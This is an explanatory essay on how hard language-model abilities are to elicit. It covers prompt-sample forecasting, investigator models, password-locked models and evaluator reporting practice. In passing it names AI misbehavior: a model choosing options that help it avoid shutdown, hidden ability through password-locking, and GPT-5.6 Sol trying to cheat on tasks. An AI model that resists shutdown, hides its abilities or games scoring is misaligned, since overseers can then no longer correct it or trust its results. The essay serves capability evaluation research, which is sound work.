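The same instructions can be worded in many ways, so Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test that was closer to real use. They sampled at least 100 complete responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts and counted the responses that contained the key word. Their forecasts of the highest probability that a prompt would produce the key word were off by 17 percentage points on average, and 75% of the time they correctly predicted whether that probability would exceed 50%. The forecasts are useful but far from precise. A response can also contain the key word without containing working instructions.

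The method also works to some extent on prompts that weren't designed to cause trouble. Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 instructions like those companies give to chatbots, such as to act as a sales or medical assistant. Under each one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions in which one option would, for example, help it avoid a shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing that option were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error was 14 points when no instruction in the test had raised the probability above 50%, which is when a developer would most want a forecast.

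### What a sample cannot foresee

The forecasts assume that the prompts people write later will resemble the ones in the test. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model and that users find new uses for it. They also made no forecasts for sets of prompts more than a thousand times larger than the test set, because checking a forecast for a billion prompts would require running all of them.

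A more basic problem is that the method works only if the best prompts in the test are somewhat effective. Suppose a model performs a task only if the prompt contains a password, and none of the 1,000 prompts in a test contains it. The ten highest scores then reflect chance differences in wording, so extending the line from them gives no information about the password. For the same reason, the method probably would not have predicted the string of gibberish in the cipher example. It can predict how much more effective the best ordinary prompt will be in a larger sample, as long as effectiveness increases smoothly.

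An optimized search might find such a string, but that would be little evidence about ordinary use. Jones and colleagues point out that optimization can find instances of a behavior that are too rare ever to come up, and can miss common ones by searching in the wrong place. A developer needs a sample of realistic prompts to learn what users will encounter, and a search to learn what a determined attacker could find.

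The forecasts can also help a tester decide how to spend a search budget. Jones and colleagues compared prompts written by two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku. If Sonnet costs ten times as much, a tester might afford either 50,000 prompts from Haiku or 5,000 from Sonnet. Choosing by forecasts based on a small sample from each was right in 63% of 223 comparisons, while always making the more common choice would have been right in 54%. The forecast-based choice was right 79% of the time when the two options actually differed by a factor of more than 100. In one example, Sonnet wrote better prompts, but the larger number from Haiku was still the better choice. The same behavior can therefore be more or less reachable depending on which model writes the prompts and what they cost.

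### Investigator models

Training can make a searcher better at finding eliciting prompts. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) train one language model, the investigator, to write prompts that make another model, the target, produce a given output. It is easy to run a model forwards from a prompt to its output, but hard to work backwards from an output to a prompt. So they run the target on a million passages of web text and train the investigator to reproduce each passage from the target's output.

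This teaches the investigator to write prompts on the right topic, but they aren't especially effective. In the next stage it generates several prompts for each output, and training favors those that make the output more probable. The investigator then tends to find a single strategy, asking the target to repeat the desired words. To get "over the lazy dog", for example, it could write "Repeat after me: over the lazy dog". That prompt contains the whole answer, whereas "The quick brown fox jumps" gets the target to complete a sentence it has already learned. In later rounds Li and colleagues penalize prompts that earlier versions of the investigator would have written, which pushes it toward other strategies.

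They tested the investigator on 4,096 outputs that the target, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, had produced from web text. The scores below are based on the log of the probability that the target gives to the desired output, so numbers closer to zero are better:

| Investigator | Average prompt | Best of several prompts | Variety of prompts (entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After learning to work backwards | −1.229 | −0.844 | 0.897 |
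| After one round of favoring effective prompts | −0.922 | −0.621 | 0.400 |
| All the penalized rounds combined | −1.150 | −0.528 | 1.432 |

The combined investigator writes worse prompts on average than the one in the second row, but its best prompts are better. It is therefore the better choice for someone who can try several prompts and keep the best, while the other is better for someone who can try only one.

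In another experiment, the investigator had to find prompts that led the model to support 3,600 false claims taken from a collection of common misconceptions. With 25 prompts per claim, it succeeded for 85% of the claims. Combining three versions of the investigator, for a total of 75 prompts per claim, raised this to 93%. For the claim that red capes anger bulls, the investigator asked which visual and auditory cues matadors use to provoke the bull, and the model described a red and yellow cape whose color and movement stimulate the bull to charge. Anyone writing about bullfighting might ask the same thing, so this misconception seems very easy to reach.

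These percentages are probably somewhat inflated, because the same model wrote each response and judged whether it supported the false claim. Some of the successes also depend on how the behavior is defined. For the claim that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires, the investigator wrote what reads like the opening of a horror story, and the model carried on in the same style. By Harding and Sharadin's test, the best explanation of that response is probably that the model was writing fiction rather than trying to answer a question about vampires.

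It is also hard to say how much work it takes to find one of these prompts. After training, the investigator needs only a few seconds to write 25 prompts for a new target, but the training used a million examples and several further rounds. The work per behavior therefore depends on whether that training is spread over searches for 3,600 behaviors or used to search for only one. Luck matters too. *AuditBench* (2026), which uses a later kind of investigator that can choose among tools, runs it 16 times on each target model with each set of tools to get reliable estimates.

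### How natural a prompt is

Automatic searches often find gibberish, which a developer can easily detect and block. Li and colleagues therefore reward the investigator for prompts that look like ordinary text. Their full objective has three parts:

average of ln p(y | x) + β₁ × variety − β₂ × average of −ln p(x)

Here x is the prompt and y is the desired output. The first part measures success at eliciting y. The last part penalizes prompts to which the target model assigns low probability, and β₂ sets the strength of that penalty. If both weights are 1, training pushes the investigator to write the prompts that most plausibly preceded y, according to the target model's probabilities.

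The choice of β₂ can decide which of two prompts is better. Suppose a plain request has ten tokens, to each of which the model gives a probability of 10%, and that it works 30% of the time. A string of gibberish also has ten tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 50,000, and works 95% of the time. These are their scores, leaving out variety:

| Weight on naturalness (β₂) | Plain request | Gibberish |
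|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.20 | −0.05 |
| 0.01 | −1.43 | −1.13 |
| 0.1 | −3.51 | −10.87 |

The gibberish scores higher than the plain request only if β₂, the weight on naturalness, is zero or very small. At 0.1, the weight Li and colleagues used in the web text experiment, the plain request scores much higher. The right value of β₂ depends on the purpose. It should be close to zero for an attacker who can paste in any string, and much higher for predicting what users will come across.

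The probability that a language model gives to a text is a convenient measure of naturalness, but it gives some odd results. A long text is less probable than a short one because it contains more tokens. A 200-token paragraph of ordinary prose, again with a probability of 10% for each token, has a log-probability of about −461, while the ten tokens of gibberish have one of −108. Taking the average per token corrects this, but then a page of legal boilerplate may count as more natural than a hurried question with two spelling mistakes, even though the question is much more like what people type into a chat window. A sample of real requests would be a better standard, although outside researchers often can't get one.

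### Training instead of searching

Another way to bring out a behavior is to fine-tune the model until it does the task. Harding and Sharadin suggest that the computing power this takes could measure how hard the ability is to elicit. They count a fine-tuned model as a new model, so its success is only indirect evidence about the old one. But if fine-tuning takes very little computing power compared with the original training, they think the old model probably had the ability already.

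Suppose a developer trains a model on 2 trillion tokens, and the model then learns to perform a task from 100 examples of 500 tokens each, which it sees 20 times. The fine-tuning processes a million tokens, or one two-millionth of the number in the original training. It is hard to believe that a model could learn to program from so little data.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested how well this works on models that definitely had the ability. They trained *password-locked models*, which perform well when the prompt contains a specific password and imitate a much weaker model otherwise. For programming, they trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to answer as badly as a 1-billion-parameter model unless the prompt contained the password. They then fine-tuned the locked models without the password and measured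 how much of the hidden performance came back.

Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model *possesses* a capability if it performs well under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't provide the capability. A request to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but a prompt that contains a French dictionary isn't. They call a capability *hidden* from a person if the right prompt exists but that person doesn't know it. A locked model's programming ability is hidden from an auditor who doesn't know the password, but not from whoever chose it.

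On tasks that require long answers, training on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. The difference may come from how much information each example contains. Choosing one answer from four conveys at most two bits, while a worked solution contains a whole page of good work. The number of examples is therefore no more consistent a measure than the number of soft-prompt tokens.

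One solved problem can't teach a model to program, so the example must have worked mainly by eliciting an ability the model already had. Another result supports this. Training on one branch of mathematics usually recovered performance on the others, often even when each branch had its own password. Algebra examples contain little information about geometry, but they show the model that it should answer correctly.

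### The same ability at different prices

The effort needed to recover a locked ability depended heavily on the method. With weaker demonstrations, from a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, Greenblatt and colleagues recovered only part of the performance, however many examples they used. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the performance on programming and on explaining errors in code. It did much worse on mathematics when the locked model imitated a model that was very bad at mathematics, because the locked model then almost never produced a correct answer to reinforce. Someone who had tried only reinforcement learning might have concluded that the mathematical ability was absent or very hard to elicit, yet a few good examples were enough to recover it.

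How the model was locked also mattered. Greenblatt and colleagues trained some very small models to apply sequences of simple functions. Models locked from the start needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that first learned the task and were then locked. Most of the other experiments used the second kind, so they may make hidden abilities look easier to recover than they are.

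Greenblatt and colleagues mention other reasons for caution. A password is a simple switch, while a model might fail to show an ability for much more complicated reasons. They also did not try to make their models resist prompting. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), which builds test models whose hidden knowledge is harder to elicit, argues that success on a model whose abilities are easy to elicit shows only how weak the model is.

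The main objection to measuring reachability by fine-tuning is that the training may have taught the ability. Donoway and colleagues observe that a model with a hidden ability and a model without it can start from the same score, and both can improve with training. Success after a little training doesn't always show that the ability was already there. A few decoded messages might reveal the key to a cipher, for example, just as an optimized prompt might contain it. Such success is much better evidence of an existing ability when the task is programming, which takes a great deal to learn, than when the model may have lacked only something as small as a key.

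As with optimized prompts, the natural control is to repeat the procedure on a similar model that is known to lack the ability. Password-locking gives experimenters a model they know has the ability, but not the comparison model that lacks it.

The amount of fine-tuning required does help with the hardest Lehrer case for language models, in which a model never attempts hate speech under any prompt and would need different parameters to try. It gives a rough idea of how far away the closest model that tries is, much as Stalnaker's rule selects the closest world in which Larry reaches for the candy. If one session of therapy would cure Larry and another patient would need ten years, Larry is closer to being able to take a candy, although neither can take one today.

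### Choosing a measure

None of these quantities measures reachability for everyone. A chat user can't fine-tune a commercial model's parameters or insert a soft prompt, so a low fine-tuning cost and a short conditional distance may make no difference to what she can get the model to do. Both matter a great deal once a company publishes the parameters. Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind write in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that testers can already quantify how difficult a dangerous capability is to access, but that more research is needed to relate this difficulty to the overall risk. Part of the reason is that the risk also depends on how many people are searching and how much they can spend.

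The measures can also put the same two behaviors in opposite orders:

| Measure | What a tester needs | A case in which it disagrees with another measure |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one success in n uses | Prompts like those users write, and an estimate of n | A behavior with a 1-in-100,000 chance under every prompt counts as easier to reach in a million uses than one that only an unknown password produces. The highest elicitation probability under any prompt gives the opposite order. |
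| Highest elicitation probability among n prompts | Token probabilities, or many sampled outputs for each prompt | A behavior that one prompt in 1,000 produces half the time counts as easier than one that every prompt produces 1% of the time. The chance of at least one success in 1,000 uses gives the opposite order. |
| An investigator's success rate with a fixed number of prompts | A description of the behavior, a way to score outputs, and computing power for training | A behavior like those the investigator practiced on counts as easier than an unfamiliar one, even if ordinary users run into the unfamiliar one more often. |
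| Naturalness of the best prompt, per token | A language model's probabilities for the text | A behavior that needs a page of ordinary prose counts as easier than one that needs three strange tokens. Prompt length gives the opposite order. |
| Conditional distance | The model's parameters, examples of the task and a training program | A behavior that one soft-prompt token produces counts as easier than one that takes ten, even if only the second has a text prompt that works. |
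| Fine-tuning cost | The model's parameters, and either good examples or a way to score outputs | Locked programming, which one example often recovers, counts as easier than locked multiple-choice questions, which take hundreds. For someone who knows the password, both are equally easy. |

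## Whose ability it is when only an unusual prompt brings it out

Companies use a hypothetical language model called Heron to check their software. When users paste in a program and ask whether it has a security flaw, Heron usually gives general advice about safe programming and identifies the flaw only 2% of the time. Then an engineer with the model's parameters spends $40,000 on an automatic search and finds a meaningless string of 30 tokens. With the string in front of the request, Heron identifies the flaw in 70% of programs not used in the search. Thirty tokens hold far too little information to teach a model to find flaws in unfamiliar programs, so we can assume that the string gets Heron to use something it learned in training.

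The three views differ on whether Heron could find security flaws before the engineer found the string. On the *intrinsic view*, it could, because its parameters were already the same. On the *access view*, it couldn't, because neither Heron nor its ordinary users could have produced the string. On the *budget view*, the question is incomplete until it specifies who is searching for a prompt and what resources they have.

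### The intrinsic view

Suppose the engineer has one copy of Heron and a bank has another, and nobody at the bank has heard of the string. The copies have the same parameters, so they would give any output with the same probability if they received the same prompt. It would be odd if only the engineer's copy could find security flaws. This is the best argument that the ability is Heron's own and that the string only changes the conditions.

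Harding and Sharadin hold a version of this view. They cite a 2023 study by Mirchandani and colleagues, in which language models did significantly better on a set of abstract reasoning puzzles when the researchers divided the input into tokens differently. Few people would say the new division gave the models a skill they had lacked.

But the parameters also stay the same when a prompt contains all the answers, so the intrinsic view still needs a way to tell prompts that reveal an ability from prompts that supply one. METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models, suggested a way to do this in its guidelines for evaluators. The guidelines call a failure "spurious" if adding the same general text to every prompt, such as today's date or an explanation of how the tools work, would fix it, and "real" if the model needs a hint about the particular task.

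Heron's string is the same for every program, which makes its failures look spurious. But METR also expects the fix for a spurious failure to work on nearly every other kind of task. If the string made Heron worse at everything else, METR would call the failures "tradeoffs" and let the evaluator choose whether to correct them during the test. METR describes these guidelines as untested, reasoned guesses.

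Larry, the man with the aversion to red candy, is a harder case for the intrinsic view. Suppose a 30-note tune would suspend his aversion for a minute, but nobody has ever played it. Hearing the tune would change Larry no more permanently than a prompt changes Heron. If Heron could find security flaws all along, it seems Larry could take a red candy all along. Yet we would still excuse him for not taking one away from a choking toddler.

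A defender can reply that Larry has a general ability but is never in a position to use it. But on Vetter and Jaster's account he lacks the general ability too, because he has the aversion in almost all circumstances. Heron's case is similar, since almost all of its prompts lack the string. So the defender has to explain why the unknown string gives Heron an ability if the unknown tune doesn't give Larry one, or accept that both have one.

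### The access view

The access view follows Lehrer and Chisholm. Heron would find flaws if it received the string, but that doesn't give it the ability to find them if nobody can supply the string. The best argument for the view is that people rely on claims about what a model can do. If the bank bought Heron because it was advertised as able to find security flaws, the bank would have a fair complaint on learning that this requires a string only one engineer knows.

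The access view has a difficulty, as in the cipher example. When the engineer posts the string on a public forum, the view implies that Heron gains an ability, although its parameters stay the same.

Things sometimes gain properties without any change in the things themselves. When a locksmith fits a door with a lock that matches an existing key, the key can now open that door, though it could already open locks of that shape. Similarly, posting the string can make it true that Heron finds flaws for the bank, though it was already true that Heron finds flaws when it receives the string.

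This explains how a stranger's discovery could matter, but the access view still makes a model's abilities depend on who its ordinary users are. Harding and Sharadin mention customer-service systems that turn a customer's choice from a fixed menu of questions into a prompt. Suppose Heron's only users chose from six questions about parcel deliveries. On the access view, Heron couldn't write a limerick. This is true of the parcel service but a strange thing to say about Heron, since another company could put the same model behind an ordinary chat window the next day.

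The word "reach" is also ambiguous. If reaching a prompt means knowing it, then Heron supposedly couldn't find flaws during the engineer's search, yet that is when it found its first ones. If it means being able to discover the prompt, then Heron could find flaws before the search, at least for anyone with the engineer's skills and money.

### What people can do with a model

Harding and Sharadin distinguish "the model is able to do X" from "a user is able to do X using the model". Their example is that inexperienced programmers might be able to create malicious software using a model that can't create it by itself. Conversely, Heron might describe a flaw correctly to someone who doesn't understand the description and so can't repair the program. Harding and Sharadin leave it to later work to explain when one kind of ability implies the other.

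The access view seems attractive largely because it fits what users can do. Posting the string changes what people can do with Heron, much as publishing a recipe changes what people can do with an oven. If the view is about users' abilities, the stranger's discovery is no longer puzzling, but then the view is not a theory of what Heron can do.

User ability also needs its own tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, describes assessments in which novices work through a simulated series of steps toward a biological attack, with and without a model. The assessments measure how much access to the model changes the novices' success rate.

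For a harmless comparison, suppose 10% of novice programmers can repair a flawed program unaided, 12% can with Heron, and 30% can with Heron and the string. The string raises the novices' success rate by 18 percentage points, although it raises Heron's own score by 68 points, to 70%. Experts who already repair 80% of such programs might gain nothing. Heron's score alone can't predict these results, because users also have to understand the output and act on it.

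### The budget view

The budget view adds two things to the original claim:

Model M can do X for searcher S with budget b if and only if S, using at most b, would probably find a prompt that gets M to do X reliably on new queries.

The budget includes time, computing power and access to the model. A searcher who already knows a suitable prompt needs almost none of it.

The main attraction of this view is that the bank and the engineer no longer disagree. Heron can find flaws for an engineer with $40,000 and the model's parameters, but not for a bank employee with a chat window and an afternoon, just as a house can be affordable for one buyer and not for another. Posting the string cuts the cost for everyone else from about $40,000 to nothing. That drop explains why the discovery matters without implying that Heron has changed.

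The word "probably" is necessary because searches depend on luck. Suppose one run of the search program costs $10,000 and finds a suitable string 44% of the time. Four independent runs cost $40,000 and have a 90% chance of at least one success. An engineer who succeeded on the first run might report a cost of $10,000. About one engineer in 18 would fail five times in a row and might conclude that Heron can't find flaws.

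The hardest question for the budget view is whether any ability is simply the model's own. A model that translates "good morning" into French on request surely can translate it, and it would be pedantic to ask for whom. The budget view is consistent with this, because every searcher can produce the request with almost no effort, so the answer is the same whichever searcher we name.

Heron's parameters determine which prompts make it find flaws and how reliably, whether or not anyone knows those prompts. That whole pattern belongs to the model. The searcher and the search budget determine which part of it people discover. The intrinsic view is therefore right that the discovery didn't change Heron, but nobody can say simply whether Heron is able to find flaws without deciding which prompts count.

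### Heron from three positions

Suppose a competing model, Plover, is much better than Heron at finding flaws when people simply ask, but improves little with a better prompt:

| Searcher and budget | Heron | Plover |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user, no search | 2% | 40% |
| Skilled user, one day with a chat window | 6% | 43% |
| Engineer, the parameters and $40,000 | 70% | 45% |

The company that sells Heron wants to predict ordinary use. If customers submit 100,000 flawed programs a month, it should expect Heron to find about 2,000 flaws. Someone who heard only that Heron can find flaws 70% of the time might expect 70,000. If the string became public and customers used it in 1% of requests, Heron would find about 2,700, and at 10% it would find 8,800. On the access view, Heron gains the ability once enough users can reach the string, but the company needs to know how many will use it.

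An assessor wants to limit what a determined attacker could get from Heron. Relying on the access view would be dangerous here, because before the string became public, it implied that Heron couldn't find flaws. The assessor needs the 70% figure in the bottom row of the table, but that is only what one engineer achieved with $40,000. A government agency with $4 million might find a better string, and a criminal might buy the existing one for $500. The result is good evidence that a well-equipped attacker could reach 70%, but only weak evidence that this is the maximum.

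The top and bottom rows give opposite answers about which model is better at finding flaws. HELM, a 2022 framework by Liang and colleagues for comparing language models, used the same prompts for every model and deliberately avoided "model-specific incantations". They accepted that other prompts would give better results and might change the ranking, but they considered prompts part of user behavior.

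Harding and Sharadin object that this confuses what a model can do with what users can do with it. Their standard is to test each model under the prompts that suit it best. By that standard, Heron is the better model if the researcher's setting allows the string, and Plover is better if it doesn't. The researcher could publish every row instead of choosing.

Giving both models the same search budget isn't entirely fair either, because the search method may suit one of them better. As a mild example, METR (2026) compared the *time horizons* of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 in different scaffolds. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR tested each model in one of METR's own general-purpose scaffolds and in the scaffold built by the model's developer.

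The developers' scaffolds made no clear difference. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Anthropic's scaffold came out ahead in 50.7% of the samples and OpenAI's in 14.5%. But preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in one of METR's two scaffolds and GPT-5 in the other. If so, using either scaffold for both models would favor one of them.

### How hard evaluators search

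Evaluators of dangerous capabilities mostly aim for something like the budget view, with an attacker as the searcher. Shah and colleagues define capability elicitation as finding the score a model could probably reach with as much enhancement as a motivated bad actor would carry out. The enhancement can be prompting, fine-tuning or extra computation while the model runs. They cite Glazunov and Brand, who in 2024 raised scores on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times by, for example, giving the model tools and having it reason step by step.

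Shah and colleagues see no natural point for an evaluator to stop, because there is always some way to improve a model's score. They think that trying to put in more effort than any likely attacker would probably be too conservative and a poor use of time that could go into safety. They call the right amount of effort an open question.

The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025) describes a checklist its researchers use. They should fix obvious failures, give the model suitable tools and try every prompting technique that might help. They also report techniques that didn't work, so that colleagues needn't repeat them. The institute relates the results to attackers with different levels of technical skill, subject knowledge and computing resources. However, researchers can try only the techniques they know about, so a model can pass this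 test and fail it a year later with its parameters unchanged.

Some developers' safety frameworks contain a similar rule. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's commitment that the resources it applies to elicitation "should be extrapolated out to those available to actors" in the relevant threat models. The paper gives the company 75% on this criterion and recommends that the framework specify what resources it assumes attackers have and how much computing power goes into fine-tuning.

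Zhang (2026) argues in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that this vagueness is common, and proposes describing an attacker by six attributes before testing begins: technical sophistication, knowledge of the subject, organization, infrastructure, money and time. For Heron, the assessor would have to choose between the criminal with $500 and the agency with $4 million before seeing any results. The proposal comes from a master's project and is not established practice.

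A test can specify the attacker and still be inconclusive. Zhang reports that Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 extensively in February 2026 and still couldn't confidently rule out that it would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic warned that ruling out the next level of capability might soon be difficult or impossible with its current methods.

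METR's 2024 guidelines describe how to estimate, without carrying out an attacker's whole search, what the attacker could achieve. Evaluators improve the model's setup on a set of practice tasks, then run the real test and correct any remaining spurious failures. These include ethical refusals, so a model that refuses can still count as able to do the task. The evaluators then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to find one.

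An honest evaluator could have made that declaration about Heron the day before the engineer began her search. A second team would help only if it tried a different kind of search.

Outside evaluators also rely on the developer for access and information. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) received from OpenAI the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's unedited reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's scaffold. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the results. In its earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR based its risk assessment partly on what OpenAI had told it about elicitation. In such evaluations, METR therefore searches for eliciting prompts with OpenAI's help, which may be more help than most attackers have.

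### What a report should include

A sentence such as "Heron finds 70% of flaws" leaves out everything that the company, the assessor and the researcher disagree about. Existing forms of reporting supply different parts of the missing information.

The most common addition to the model is the setup. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on time horizons, treats what it tests as an agent, made up of a model and a scaffold. METR's later comparison of scaffolds also gives the token budget, 8 million for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. When METR gave Opus 4.5 a budget of 32 million tokens in Anthropic's scaffold, the result barely changed.

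This budget is for running the model, which is separate from the budget for finding a prompt. Heron's string cost $40,000 to find but costs a fraction of a cent to use. Conversely, anyone can think of the instruction "keep trying until the program works", but following it can take millions of tokens. A report should give both budgets because someone who can afford one may not be able to afford the other.

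McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Under the standard, a report includes the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the elicitation techniques, the number of runs and the results under alternative conditions. These details help readers judge whether a low score reflects the model's limits, weak elicitation or a safeguard that an attacker might get around. McCaslin and colleagues also mention others' proposals to report computing budgets and register the analysis in advance.

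The forms compare as follows:

| Form of report | Prompts and setup | Searcher | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single score | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| METR's comparison of scaffolds | Scaffold | The evaluator, by implication | Tokens for running the model |
| McCaslin and colleagues' standard | Elicitation techniques and active safeguards | Indirectly, through the threat model | No separate question in the summary checklist |
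| Zhang's attacker profile | Not part of the profile | Six attributes | Money and time, as two of the attributes |
| Scores for several searchers and budgets, as in the table for Heron and Plover | Best prompt found at each level | Stated | Stated |

The last form is the most informative and the most expensive, since evaluators have to repeat the search at each level. A cheaper version would report two levels, ordinary requests and the most thorough search that the evaluators could afford. For Heron, it might read:

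*Requests written by ordinary users led Heron to identify 2% of flaws. An engineer with the parameters made four search runs at $10,000 each. The best string led Heron to identify the flaw in 350 of 500 new programs, or 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 66% to 74%.*

Even this leaves out how the evaluators scored the outputs, which can matter more than the prompt. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat on tasks more often than any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Harding and Sharadin's procedure would presumably discard the cheating attempts, on the ground that a model that games the scoring isn't attempting the task.

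Evaluators also have to decide whether to publish the prompt. Other researchers need it to check the result, but it might help attackers. McCaslin and colleagues recommend leaving sensitive details out of the public report, giving them to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and publishing a statement from that body. Heron's evaluators would have a further reason to do this, because anyone could copy a published string instead of spending $40,000 to find it.
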